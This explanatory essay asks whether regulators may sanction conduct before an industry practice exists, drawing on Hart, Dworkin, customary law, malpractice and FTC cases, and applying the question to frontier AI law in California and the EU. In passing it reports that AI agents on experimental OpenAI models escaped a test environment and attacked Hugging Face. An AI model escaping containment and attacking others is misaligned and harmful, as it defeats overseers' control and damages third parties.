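# Do enforceable conduct rules need an established practice behind them? The general question and the case of frontier AI

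## What it means for a conduct rule to require practice

A conduct rule is a requirement on how a person or firm acts, such as the rule that drivers must stop at a red light or that a drug company must run trials before it sells a new medicine. A rule that assigns powers, such as one that lets a city council set parking fees, is not a conduct rule. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a conduct rule, such as a fine, a suspension, expulsion from a trade body or a ban on sale. Many conduct rules wrote into law what careful people in a trade already did. Legal philosophers and scholars of regulation disagree about whether the practice has to come first, or whether a rule-maker may punish people for falling short of a standard that they never agreed to and that few of them yet follow.

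The question now has practical consequences for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed that outside experts examine such models and that governments consider giving a public authority the power to punish firms that fell short. They also conceded that some of the stricter safety practices were "nascent". Three years later, regulators can now punish firms, but developers still share only some of the practices. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15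 million since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent out the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Regulators also have incidents to investigate. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public.

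### One release, four possible duties

Suppose a frontier developer releases a new model without letting anyone outside the company test it for dangerous capabilities. Of its five main rivals, three pay for outside tests before every release and two do not. A regulator fines the developer. These facts are not enough to determine whether the fine is justified, because that depends on where the duty to test came from.

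If nobody ever wrote the duty down, the regulator would be relying on custom. International lawyers have a detailed account of how custom becomes law, since states have no common legislature. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, names two elements in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*: a general practice, and acceptance of that practice as law. The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, but the Commission sets no minimum duration. If the same held for companies, an industry with three years of habits could already have customs. But testing by three rivals out of five is weak evidence of a general practice. The regulator would also have to show that those three test because they believe they must, and not only because customers like to see a certificate. A fine for breach of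 custom therefore looks hard to defend here.

The developer may instead have made a promise. For example, its published safety framework, a document that sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, may have said that outside experts would test every major release. What rivals do is then irrelevant, and the regulator has to show the promise, the breach, and a law that penalizes breaking such promises. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for "loss of control" dangers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the omission could be a breach of SB 53, California's frontier AI law. A developer that had promised nothing would escape this sort of fine, which is a problem if the firms that make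 no promises are also the careless ones.

A legislature could also name the test, for example by barring the sale of any model above a stated size until an accredited laboratory has put it through a listed set of evaluations. The regulator then needs to show only that the statute was in force and that the developer skipped the test. If all five rivals had skipped it too, all six firms would owe the fine. The rivals' conduct might still bear on whether the statute was sensible (perhaps no laboratory can yet run the evaluations), but that is mostly a complaint for the legislature.

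The hardest case is a statute that requires only "appropriate" care. This is an open standard, a requirement in general words whose content courts and regulators settle case by case. The European Union's AI Act has wording of this kind. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes one of the Act's duties as requiring labs to take "appropriate measures". Under an open standard, practice matters again as evidence. The three rivals that test show that testing is feasible and affordable, while the two that do not test give the developer an argument that a competent firm can do without it. A judge could reasonably rule either way, and the developer could not have been sure beforehand which way the ruling would go.

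Real enforcers combine these grounds. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta sues under general statutes on unfair competition and nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which is an argument from an open standard. He also alleges that the company assured the public of strict control over its experiments while failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to an argument from a broken promise. In Europe, the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered "external evaluation" among other things, according to remarks by its vice-president Henna Virkkunen relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The imaginary developer went without such evaluation.

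### Habit, practice, agreement and notice

An established practice is a pattern of behavior that most of a group follow and treat as the standard for judging members. Kaplan (2021), in *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, uses street crossing to distinguish a rule from a mere regularity. Most people walk across the street instead of skipping, and most cross at the crosswalk. Skipping is just unusual, but many onlookers think people ought not to jaywalk. The judgment need not be a moral one. Kaplan's example is the dinner-table rule that port is passed to the left, which a guest can break without anyone thinking the guest wicked.

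Both halves of the definition have wide support among philosophers who follow or argue with the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart. Perry, in *The Internal Aspect of Social Rules*, treats it as common ground that a society has a rule only if its members generally do as the rule says and enough of them have the right attitude to it, but adds that this attitude has proven difficult to explain. No one puts a number on "enough" either. That hardly matters for a rule about crossing the street, but it matters a good deal in an industry of six firms, where one firm's change of mind can raise the share of firms that test from a half to two-thirds.

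What happens when a frontier developer stops outside testing is therefore better evidence of an established practice than a count of tests, which cannot distinguish a standard from a habit. Testing was a habit if rivals merely note the change, but it had become a standard if they criticize the firm and it feels obliged to give an excuse.

Prior agreement is acceptance of a rule, before the breach, by those whom it binds. It differs from notice, which requires only a chance to know the rule. A driver who passes a new speed-limit sign has notice of the limit but has not agreed to it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that firms can follow to show that they meet their legal duties. The EU's AI Office expects a developer either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents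 such companies. Developers that signed have agreed to the code, while those that did not have at least had notice of what the office is looking for.

Agreement on a rule can also come before the practice. By the end of July 2026, more than 180 organizations had signed a voluntary code on the EU's transparency requirements, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The requirements, which took effect two days after that report, oblige companies to label AI-generated images and tell people when they are talking to a machine. The signatures are good evidence of agreement, but somebody has to check whether the signatories label their images.

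### Three senses of "require"

The claim that a conduct rule requires practice can mean that the rule does not exist, and so cannot be broken, until people follow it. It can mean that the rule is unfair to enforce without practice, either because people could not have known what would count as a breach or because it is wrong to single out one person for what many do. Or it can mean that the rule does not work without practice, because a penalty changes little where nobody shares the standard behind it.

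Some of these claims can be true of a rule while others are false. Suppose a town council bans glass bottles from the first of June on a beach where people have always brought them. It announces the ban in the local paper and puts a sign at every entrance. On the first of June the rule exists, even though no practice supports it yet, because the council had the power to make it. A fine that morning is fair on most accounts, because the bather walked past a sign. But with one warden and two thousand bathers who see no harm in a bottle, the ban may achieve very little until a practice forms and people start to frown at each other's bottles.

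The rule against cutting in line at a bakery depends on practice for its existence, because no authority laid it down. If customers stopped lining up and stopped objecting to people who cut in, there would be no rule to enforce, fairly or unfairly.

A penalty can also work without being fair. Imagine that the Commission fined the developer in the example 3% of its turnover under the word "appropriate", with no guidance published and no settled practice to go by. The other developers would probably all be commissioning outside tests within months. The fined firm would still have a decent complaint that it could not have known. (Practice is not the only cure for that complaint. The Commission could have published guidance first.)

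Someone who objects that it is too early to punish frontier developers could mean that no rule exists yet, that punishment would be unfair, or that a rule would not work without practice behind it. Different things would count against each claim. The first depends on what makes something a rule, which is a question for legal philosophy and, in court, for the text of the statute. The second calls for moral and legal argument. The third is a question of fact, which experiments and the history of other industries can help answer.

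### Four views and where they part

One view is that shared practice must come first, because a penalty is legitimate only where it upholds a standard that a group's members already keep and expect of each other. Defenders of fair notice reply that the state owes anyone it punishes only a clear public rule, in force before the breach. Others would have the firms agree on rules and police each other, arguing that they know the work best and that each of them suffers when one causes a scandal. A more modest option is for the regulator to make every firm write its own safety plan and then punish departures from it, so that the firms need no common practice.

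Part of the disagreement is about what fairness requires. If it requires only a warning, the developer in the example has no complaint under a statute that names the test, even if it is the first firm to pay such a fine. If fairness also requires a standard that the group accepts, the developer can cite the two rivals that do not test as part of its defense.

It is also unclear whether sanctions work while people still disagree about the rule. The two rivals might learn from the fine and start testing, or they might think it arbitrary and tell the regulator as little as they can. That would make regulation harder, because regulators depend on developers for much of what they know. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But this is one side's account in a lawsuit, and a company under investigation has reasons to withhold information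 whatever it thinks of the rule.

It is also unclear whether firms will police each other. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. In the SB 53 dispute, a watchdog group, not a competitor, made the accusation that Forlini reported. One case proves little, but if rivals usually keep quiet when a firm skips a test, no one is enforcing the rules under a plan that relies on firms to police each other. Those who believe in shared practice would also lose their best evidence that testing is a standard rather than just a habit. Plans that firms write for themselves have a similar weakness. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories point out that the heaviest European duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the means to check those declarations.

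The last question is whether a rule-maker can know enough to write a good rule before practice forms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench policies that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The incidents of 2026 give some support to the worry about acting early. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews 2026) raises doubt about whether the AI Act reaches models that escape during testing. But it is not clear that more experience would have helped in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB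 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, calls the gap in SB 53 a mistake.

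## The view that shared practice must come first

A regulator that fines a company accuses it of breaking a duty, which is more serious than accusing it of acting unwisely. Dworkin (1972), in *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, illustrates the difference with gifts to charity. People may think a neighbor ought to give to a certain charity, but they cannot demand the money, or punish him for keeping it, unless he has a duty to give. Anyone who imposes a penalty therefore has to explain where the duty came from.

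Defenders of shared practice answer that it comes from standards the group already keeps. On their view, a requirement that nobody follows or expects others to follow is only a demand from someone powerful, even if it is written into law. Punishing people under it uses force on them, probably to little effect, because they will obey only while someone is watching. They conclude that the regulator should wait until a practice has formed. The argument takes its account of what rules are from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and its account of how written law works from another, Lon Fuller. Neither was writing about regulating an industry, and Hart would have rejected the conclusion.

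### Hart's two conditions

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asked where law gets its authority, a puzzle Kaplan retraces. Legislatures get their power to make laws from other laws, such as a constitution. Something must have made those laws valid too, and the chain cannot go back forever. Hart ended it at what he called the rule of recognition, which a country's judges use to tell what counts as law. One example is the rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law. The rule of recognition exists because judges follow it and criticize colleagues who do not, not because a higher law makes it valid.

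The general account of social rules that philosophers find in Hart's book is called the practice theory. It treats the two parts of an established practice as conditions for a rule: enough members of a group regularly do something, and enough of them treat that pattern as a standard for judging what people do.

This theory appeals to people who doubt the wisdom of early enforcement because it explains rules without a lawgiver and traces even the authority of parliaments back to something people do. But Kaplan states the two conditions as sufficient for a rule. The view that practice must come first also requires them to be necessary, so that nothing else could make a rule. Critics have disputed both that the conditions are sufficient and that they are necessary.

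### Fuller on expectations

Fuller was more interested in how people use rules to deal with each other. In *Law as an Instrument of Social Control and Law as a Facilitation* (1975), he describes custom as a pattern of expectations that people form about each other from past dealings. For example, drivers in many societies passed oncoming traffic on the right long before a statute required it.

He argues that written law works only if people already share expectations of this sort. Legislators word a bill with the courts' reading habits in mind. If judges who have always read statutes narrowly suddenly read them broadly, they do an injustice to people who planned around the old reading. Judges and lawyers also conduct much of a trial without printed rules, because they know what to expect of each other. Commercial law goes further and adopts custom directly. The Uniform Commercial Code, a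 model statute for business dealings in the United States, recognizes a "usage of trade," a way of dealing so regular that merchants may expect each other to keep to it.

On this account, a statute requiring "adequate" outside testing of AI models would work well only if developers, testing laboratories and officials already largely agreed on what counts as adequate. This is a serious objection to open-ended standards but a weaker one to a statute that specifies the test. The expectations in Fuller's examples are mostly about how courts and officials behave, and a new duty can meet them from its first day if judges read it as they read every other statute.

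Fuller also gives an example in which enforcement comes first. In parts of many cities, he writes, strangers stay away because they fear for their safety. If the law against violence worked there, people could start to deal with each other, which might in time reduce their distrust. Laboratory experiments with punishment are better evidence than anything in Fuller about whether penalties can work before people share the standard.

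### Rules that nobody may enforce

The philosopher G. J. Warnock argued in 1971 that a group can meet both of Hart's conditions without having a rule. His example came from cricket, but Kaplan uses the baseball version that later writers introduced. A batter who has had three strikes walks back to the dugout, and players and fans would object if he stayed. Fielders move closer to home plate when a weak hitter is at bat, because the ball will probably not travel far, and players and fans disapprove of a fielder who stays back. Both patterns are regular, and people criticize departures from both. Yet only the batter seems to be under a rule. A fielder who stays back has only played badly, and no umpire will penalize her.

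Kaplan replies that the fielder does break a rule, though it is a rule of accepted strategy and not one of baseball. He borrows John Rawls's distinction between rules that summarize what people take to be good reasons for an act and rules that do not, such as the one about three strikes. A summary rule can be mistaken and still be a rule. Kaplan gives the example of the folk advice to drink eight glasses of water a day, which many people hold each other to although it has little basis. Likewise, a fielder might study the data and correctly conclude that moving in loses games, but he would still break the rule by not moving in.

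This seems to succeed as a defense of Hart, but it weakens the case for tying penalties to practice. Most safety habits at frontier developers resemble fielding strategy. Companies test models for dangerous capabilities because they think the tests find dangers. If most companies test, and criticize those that do not, Kaplan's account implies that there is a rule. But it is a rule of accepted engineering, which a developer with better data could be right to break, and nothing so far shows that anyone may fine the developer for breaking it. Kaplan notes that laws against murder are summary rules too, and courts punish murder. But their authority to punish comes from the state's enactment of those laws, and a more widespread practice would not supply it.

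### Vegetarians and babies in bonnets

Dworkin also objected that people assert duties that no practice supports. A vegetarian may say that nobody has the right to kill animals for food. She knows that very few people recognize such a duty, and she is complaining about that. She means that people already have the duty, and she would offer it as a reason why society should adopt a rule against killing animals.

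Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, answers that the objection concerns reasons rather than rules. People may have strong moral reasons not to eat meat, but that does not mean there is a rule against it. This is probably the best reply available to a defender of Hart, and it keeps social rules tied to practice. But it does not help anyone who wants regulators to wait for a practice to form, because a legislature can have strong reasons to forbid something long before the people concerned have a rule against it.

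Dworkin also pointed out that people can share a standard in two ways. In what he calls conventional morality, people think their duty depends on the shared practice. Churchgoers who bare their heads, for example, may think they would have no duty to do so if the custom lapsed. People who condemn lying usually think it would be wrong even if everyone lied, so their agreement is merely concurrent. Frontier developers probably have standards of both kinds. A common format for incident reports would be conventional, since it is useful only if other companies use it. An engineer who thinks it reckless to release an untested model presumably thinks so whatever rival companies do.

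The practice theory has difficulty even with conventional rules when people disagree about what they cover. Suppose the churchgoers agree that men must take off their hats but split evenly over baby boys in bonnets. If common behavior makes the rule, there is no rule about babies, yet both sides think they are arguing about what the rule requires. Dworkin concludes that a practice helps to justify a rule, because ignoring the practice would give offense and upset people's expectations, and that the rule can go further than the practice.

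This matters for enforcement because disputes tend to arise over borderline cases. Developers that all test their models before public release may disagree about whether to test models that are never released, such as the experimental ones behind the attack on Hugging Face. If the duty to test covered only the conduct the companies agree on, no developer could breach it by failing to test an unreleased model.

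### What Hart conceded

Hart accepted much of this criticism. In his *Postscript*, published with the second edition of his book in 1994, he limited the theory to conventional rules, where others' conformity is part of each member's reason for accepting the rule. He no longer thought it a sound explanation of morality. He added that rules may exist as soon as they are enacted, before anyone has had a chance to practice them.

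He did not accept that a social rule needs good moral grounds. Members of some societies have accepted rules that barred people of certain colors from parks and bathing beaches. This counts against any simple link between practice and just punishment, since a penalty for breaking such a rule would have a fully established practice behind it.

Adams goes further and argues that Hart never held the practice theory. He imagines a society in which people evade their taxes and celebrate doing so. The tax law is still law because a body with the power to make law passed it. In Hart's account, law still depends on practice in two ways. Judges and other officials must use the rule of recognition, and people must obey most of the system's rules, although any single rule can remain law even if nobody follows it.

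The theory therefore covers customs, etiquette and the rule by which judges recognize law, but not a statute that specifies a test. SB 53 exists because California courts treat acts of the legislature as law and most people usually obey the law, regardless of what a handful of AI companies did beforehand. In *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, Perry (2012) gives practice an even smaller role, arguing that a society has a rule when its members accept that people ought to act in a certain way, whether or not they regularly do. If Perry is right, developers who all accepted a duty to test would have a rule before any of them had run a test.

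### Custom between states, and "instant custom"

In some fields of law, however, a duty does depend on established practice. The clearest case is customary international law, which requires both a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, the belief that the law demands the conduct.

Outer space was a difficult case for this account because hardly any states had launched anything by the early 1960s. The United Nations General Assembly had already passed resolutions on how states should behave there, but its resolutions do not normally bind anyone. In a 1965 article, the international lawyer Bin Cheng argued that custom consists of *opinio juris* alone. On his view, custom could form instantly, as soon as states believed a rule was law, and a resolution could serve as evidence that they did. The phrase "instant custom" is better remembered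 than Cheng's conclusion that the resolutions on outer space did not bind the member states.

The idea of instant custom suits any field with few members and a short history, and some space lawyers still treat practice as mere evidence of what states believe the law to be. The International Law Commission's 2018 *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* kept both practice and *opinio juris* as required elements. The Commission rejected instant custom by name because some time has to pass before a practice can become general. Lee and Freeland (2003) describe the generally accepted position that a provision of a General Assembly resolution counts as customary law if it wrote down an existing custom or became one through state practice and *opinio juris*.

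States have built little space law this way. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) finds that custom has produced no coherent set of norms that states widely accept as binding, and that treaty-making has also stalled. Cheng's theory would probably not have helped, because states that disagree about what the law is have no shared belief from which an instant custom could form. His theory still required agreement, even though it did not require practice. AI developers who sign a code before changing what they do are in a somewhat similar position.

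International law relies on custom partly because countries have no shared legislature. California and the European Union do have legislatures, so the example of international law gives their regulators little reason to wait for custom before regulating AI companies.

### Doctors who set their own standard

Domestic law has its own example in medical malpractice. In an ordinary accident case, an American jury decides what reasonable care would have been. What others in the trade usually do is only evidence, because a whole trade may lag behind, as the judges held in *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932. Doctors have had the privilege of a customary-care standard, under which the jury asks only whether the doctor departed from what doctors customarily do and may not judge the custom itself.

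Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives the two usual justifications: lay jurors cannot judge medical methods, and doctors can be trusted to put patients before income. He finds the trust argument weak now that medicine is a big business. It would be even harder to make for technology companies that compete for customers.

Peters objects mainly that custom protects bad medicine. Cancer doctors were so sure of radical mastectomy that they blocked clinical trials of it for decades, while thousands of women underwent a mutilating operation that did them no good. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar prevents complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of yearly tests. Custom also puts innovators at risk. University physicians have told him that it was safer to use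 discredited methods, as their colleagues did, than to depart from them.

Custom is also hard to prove. Expert witnesses often do not know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and one physician-lawyer has suggested that only a national survey could settle the question. Frontier developers would be far easier to survey because there are so few, but the survey would not settle how many of them must follow a practice for it to count as a custom.

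American courts have been moving away from the standard. Peters counts nearly half the states as having abandoned it in law and says many others ignore it in practice. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of American law, redefined reasonable care as what similar clinicians regard as competent in similar circumstances. Under its definition, a jury can sometimes override a custom that falls short. The institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) reports, however, that many courts will for now keep relying heavily on prevailing practice. Malpractice law, the field that deferred most openly to practice, is thus giving up some of that deference, although doctors have a much longer record of shared practice than AI developers do.

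### AI work without a settled custom

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, asks whether the people who build AI models should get the same legal treatment as doctors. He defends customary care, but on different grounds from the ones Peters reports. He thinks trust has little to do with it, because courts created the doctrine when medicine and law had low prestige. Peters gives the opposite history, in which doctors gained the privilege as their status rose. Choi thinks deference to custom makes sense when the work calls for judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes happen even to competent practitioners, and society cannot do without the service.

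AI work only partly met the first condition. Much of it is routine or rests on well-understood mathematics, but before training starts, developers have to choose a learning algorithm and various settings largely by trial and error, repeating what has worked before. Bad outcomes are certainly part of the work, since a model is at best an approximation of the world. AI work did not meet the last condition, because AI services were only beginning to come into common use.

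Choi therefore favors strict liability for now, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes no matter how careful it was. He takes early aviation as his precedent. In 1938 the American Law Institute classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because pilots could not reliably control their aircraft, crashes did grave harm, and flying was neither common nor essential. Courts relaxed strict liability for aviation as flying became safe and ordinary.

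Under Choi's scheme, a developer with no settled custom to point to is more exposed to liability than a doctor is, which reverses the argument for waiting. However, strict liability makes a company pay for damage without requiring the court to decide what the company should have done, so it is not a sanction. It avoids the problem of missing practice, but it does nothing about a developer that skips a test and happens to hurt nobody.

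Choi expected strict liability to give way as AI became part of ordinary life, and that part of his argument has quickly become dated. He would have courts replace it with ordinary reasonable care where experts come to agree on baseline standards. If the work remains a matter of judgment, he would apply professional custom, which leaves room for minority schools of thought. Two developers out of six might count as such a school if they had a considered case against outside testing. Customary care, as Choi understands it, therefore accommodates disagreement among practitioners, and it matters less once they share one practice.

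A jury decides how much care is required under the reasonable care standard, while the profession decides under the professional standard, according to the legal journal Jotwell's review of Choi's article. Sharma (2025) wants AI engineering to become a true profession but doubts that a new legal standard would change much by itself, because engineers would also need self-governing institutions and a different culture. This is close to saying that the practice has to be built before courts can usefully defer to it.

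### Codifying what good firms already do

A more modest version of the view is that legislators should write into law only what good firms already do, much as the Uniform Commercial Code adopts the usages of merchants. This version doesn't depend on any claim about what makes a rule exist. Such a rule is plainly feasible, and inspectors can see how some firms already meet it. If three of a developer's five rivals pay for outside tests, a law requiring such tests would only make the others catch up.

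In that example, however, three of the six companies run the tests, so the good firms are not a majority. A legislature that copied them would be deciding for itself whose conduct is best and imposing that judgment on companies that had never accepted it. That may well be sensible, but the legislature would not be enforcing an established practice.

A legislature that instead copied what most companies do would risk writing a bad practice into law. Peters describes this problem in medicine, quoting the physician David Eddy's warning that anyone who measured what practitioners do and made that the standard would risk "installing an inappropriate practice." A developer might also delay adopting an extra precaution if it expected that precaution to become the legal minimum, although a market leader could welcome a rule that burdened its rivals more than itself.

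The more developers' practices have converged, the more a legislature could codify in this way. If no firm yet takes a precaution, the legislature would have no practice to copy, however serious the danger.

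## The view that fair notice is enough

A legislature can write a rule, publish it and set a start date even when there is no existing practice to copy. Sweden did this when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early on 3 September 1967. Everyone was used to driving on the left, and about 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. But after a long publicity campaign, hardly anyone would have called it unfair to fine a driver who was still keeping left a week after the switch.

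Defenders of fair notice think other conduct rules can work the same way. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), Hart argued that the law should penalize only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. Hart presented this as a minimum, but defenders of fair notice consider it enough. On their view, a developer had a fair opportunity to comply if it could read the statute, pay for the test and book a laboratory.

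A practical argument also supports this view. If a rule bound companies only once most of them followed it, they could keep it from ever binding them by not following it. Six firms could do this without conspiring, since each could wait for the others to follow the rule first.

However, the Swedish rule was unusually easy to obey. Drivers want to be on the same side as everyone else, and "keep right" is clear. Safety tests, by contrast, cost money, and "adequate" testing could mean many things. Much of the dispute is therefore about how precisely a company must be able to know what a rule requires.

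### Punishment without prior law

Criminal lawyers express the principle in the Latin maxim *nullum crimen, nulla poena sine lege*, which means "no crime and no punishment without law." A person cannot obey a law that does not exist yet, and officials who can make the law afterwards can choose whom to punish and then define an offense to fit.

In continental Europe, lawyers also read the maxim as requiring criminal law to be written and definite. A German court may not convict anyone based on custom, however old and widely respected. This reverses the practice view, because a conviction requires a statute rather than a shared habit.

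Companies facing regulatory fines get weaker protection than criminal defendants. The US Constitution forbids retroactive laws, but in 1798 the Supreme Court limited that ban to criminal law. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said that economic regulation may be less precise than other law, because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask the regulator what it means. Frontier developers have the lawyers to do both, though asking helps only if the regulator has an answer.

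### Crimes against peace

The hardest case for the maxim came after the Second World War. In August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed a charter for a tribunal to try German leaders at Nuremberg. The crimes it listed included "crimes against peace," which meant planning or waging aggressive war. Killing prisoners had long been a crime under the laws of war, but no international court had tried anyone for starting a war, and no treaty set a penalty for it. Defense lawyers objected that the Allies had invented the crime after the defendants had acted.

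The tribunal answered in its 1946 judgment that the crime was not new. Germany and dozens of other states had renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. The pact did not mention crimes or courts, but military courts had punished soldiers for breaking the Hague Convention of 1907 on the conduct of war, which did not mention them either. The judges also argued that the maxim is a principle of justice and does not limit the power of states. They reasoned that a leader who attacks his neighbors in breach of treaties must know he is doing wrong, so it is not unjust to punish him.

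The comparison with the Hague rules is weak. Armies were punishing breaches of the laws of war well before 1907, so soldiers could expect punishment. But no one put leaders on trial when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 or Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Judge Radhabinod Pal, who dissented at the Tokyo trial of Japanese leaders, concluded that aggressive war had not become a crime in international law. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen accepted in 1947 that the law was retroactive for the individuals on trial. He still thought it just to punish them, because they had known their acts were immoral and letting them go would have been a greater injustice.

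Kelsen's defense seems better than the tribunal's because it does not depend on finding a criminal law in the pact. The judges seem to have felt this difficulty too, since they sentenced nobody to death for crimes against peace alone. Rudolf Hess, whom they convicted only of those crimes and of conspiring to commit them, received life imprisonment.

This reasoning does not apply to most safety rules. A head of government can know without a statute that invading a neighboring country is wrong, but a developer cannot tell from conscience whether a model needs two weeks of outside testing or six. Advance publication therefore matters more for duties that are harder to infer from ordinary morality.

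One Nuremberg case is also awkward for the view that fairness requires only notice. Germany had accepted a 1936 protocol restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships, so Admiral Karl Dönitz had ample notice of the rules. The tribunal found that he had broken them, but it did not count the breaches in setting his sentence, because two of the countries judging him had done the same thing. Britain had ordered its forces to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific.

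A developer could make a similar complaint if the regulator fined it for skipping a test but didn't fine two rivals that also skipped it. But this complaint is about being singled out, and the regulator could resolve it by fining all three, without waiting for any of them to establish a practice.

### Two tugs without a working radio

Judges in accident cases often decide after the event what someone should have done. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) had to decide how much a trade's own habits count. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on the eighth, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, its pumps failed, and it sank after rescuers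 took off the crew.

The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts every morning and evening. The morning forecast on the eighth mentioned increasing winds, and four other tows put in at the breakwater that afternoon, partly because of it. The evening forecast was worse, predicting winds "fresh to strong." The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard such a report. Neither tug received it, because the only receivers on board were the masters' private sets, which did not work. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

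Only one towing line supplied its tugs with receivers. Hand nevertheless held the owner liable to the barge and cargo owners. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but he would not let a trade set its own test, because a whole trade can lag. He added that some precautions are so imperative that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

On the fair-notice view, the owner had enough warning of this duty because it could be worked out before the voyage from the facts Hand relied on. A receiver cost little and was fairly reliable if someone looked after it. A tug with half a mile of barges behind it could barely maneuver, and its master had no other way to learn of distant weather. No statute mentioned receivers. The federal statute on ships' radios dealt only with transmitters, for calling help, and Hand gave it no weight.

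The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests for requiring a precaution that nobody takes. Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all", because some tugs had radios and some did not. He held that where part of a trade thinks a device necessary, a court may say that those people were right and the others too slack. That reasoning fits the developer whose rivals are split three to two over outside testing. His remark about precautions that everyone omits went further than the dispute required, so it offers less support to technology-forcing rules, which require results that no regulated firm yet achieves.

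The tug owner also had to pay for actual losses, and there was testimony that a working radio would have prevented them. But a regulator that fines a developer for skipping a test may have no losses to cite.

### From "unfair" to "reasonable"

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which dates from 1914, forbids "unfair" business practices. The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, later tried to enforce this open standard against companies that failed to protect customers' data.

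Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment-card data of more than 600,000 people. According to Midpage's summary of *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015), the FTC alleged that Wyndham stored card data in readable text, used passwords that were easy to guess, lacked firewalls and did not watch for malware that had already been used against it. Wyndham replied that no rule specified which security measures it had to take. It claimed a right to know the FTC's standards with "ascertainable certainty" before it could be held liable.

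The appeals court held that this demanding test applies when an agency asks judges to defer to its own reading of a law. That reading may be one no outsider would have guessed, so the agency has to make it known first. In this case the judges were reading the statute themselves, so Wyndham was owed notice of what the statute required, not of the FTC's views on passwords and firewalls.

The statute defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A hotel company can weigh the cost of a firewall against the likely harm from a break-in, much as a tug owner could have weighed the price of a radio. The FTC had also published a security guide for businesses and had brought earlier complaints over similar failures. Wyndham was hacked three times, and the court thought that after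 the second attack it should have been clear that a judge might find its security inadequate.

The court decided only whether the case could go ahead, and Wyndham later settled without paying a fine. The alleged failures were also glaring. A company that had firewalls and encryption, but whose experts disagreed with the FTC's about how closely to monitor its suppliers, would have had a much stronger argument that it lacked fair notice.

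Three years later the FTC lost a case to LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, over the wording of an order. In 2005 LabMD's billing manager installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file with personal details of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and medical information, according to the National Law Review's *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down Federal Appellate Court*. The FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered it to set up a reasonable security program.

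Another appeals court threw out the order. According to Justia's summary of *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice. They objected that the order prohibited nothing and told LabMD to overhaul its program to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness."

The reason is how FTC orders are enforced. Breaching one can lead to civil penalties or a finding of contempt, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2018) explains that the agency would have needed clear and convincing evidence of the breach. The court imagined a hearing in which the FTC's expert testified that a reasonable program includes a particular safeguard and LabMD's expert testified that it does not. Because the order did not mention the safeguard, a judge could not find that LabMD had clearly disobeyed. A judge who sided with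 the FTC would be adding a term to the order and punishing LabMD for having already broken it.

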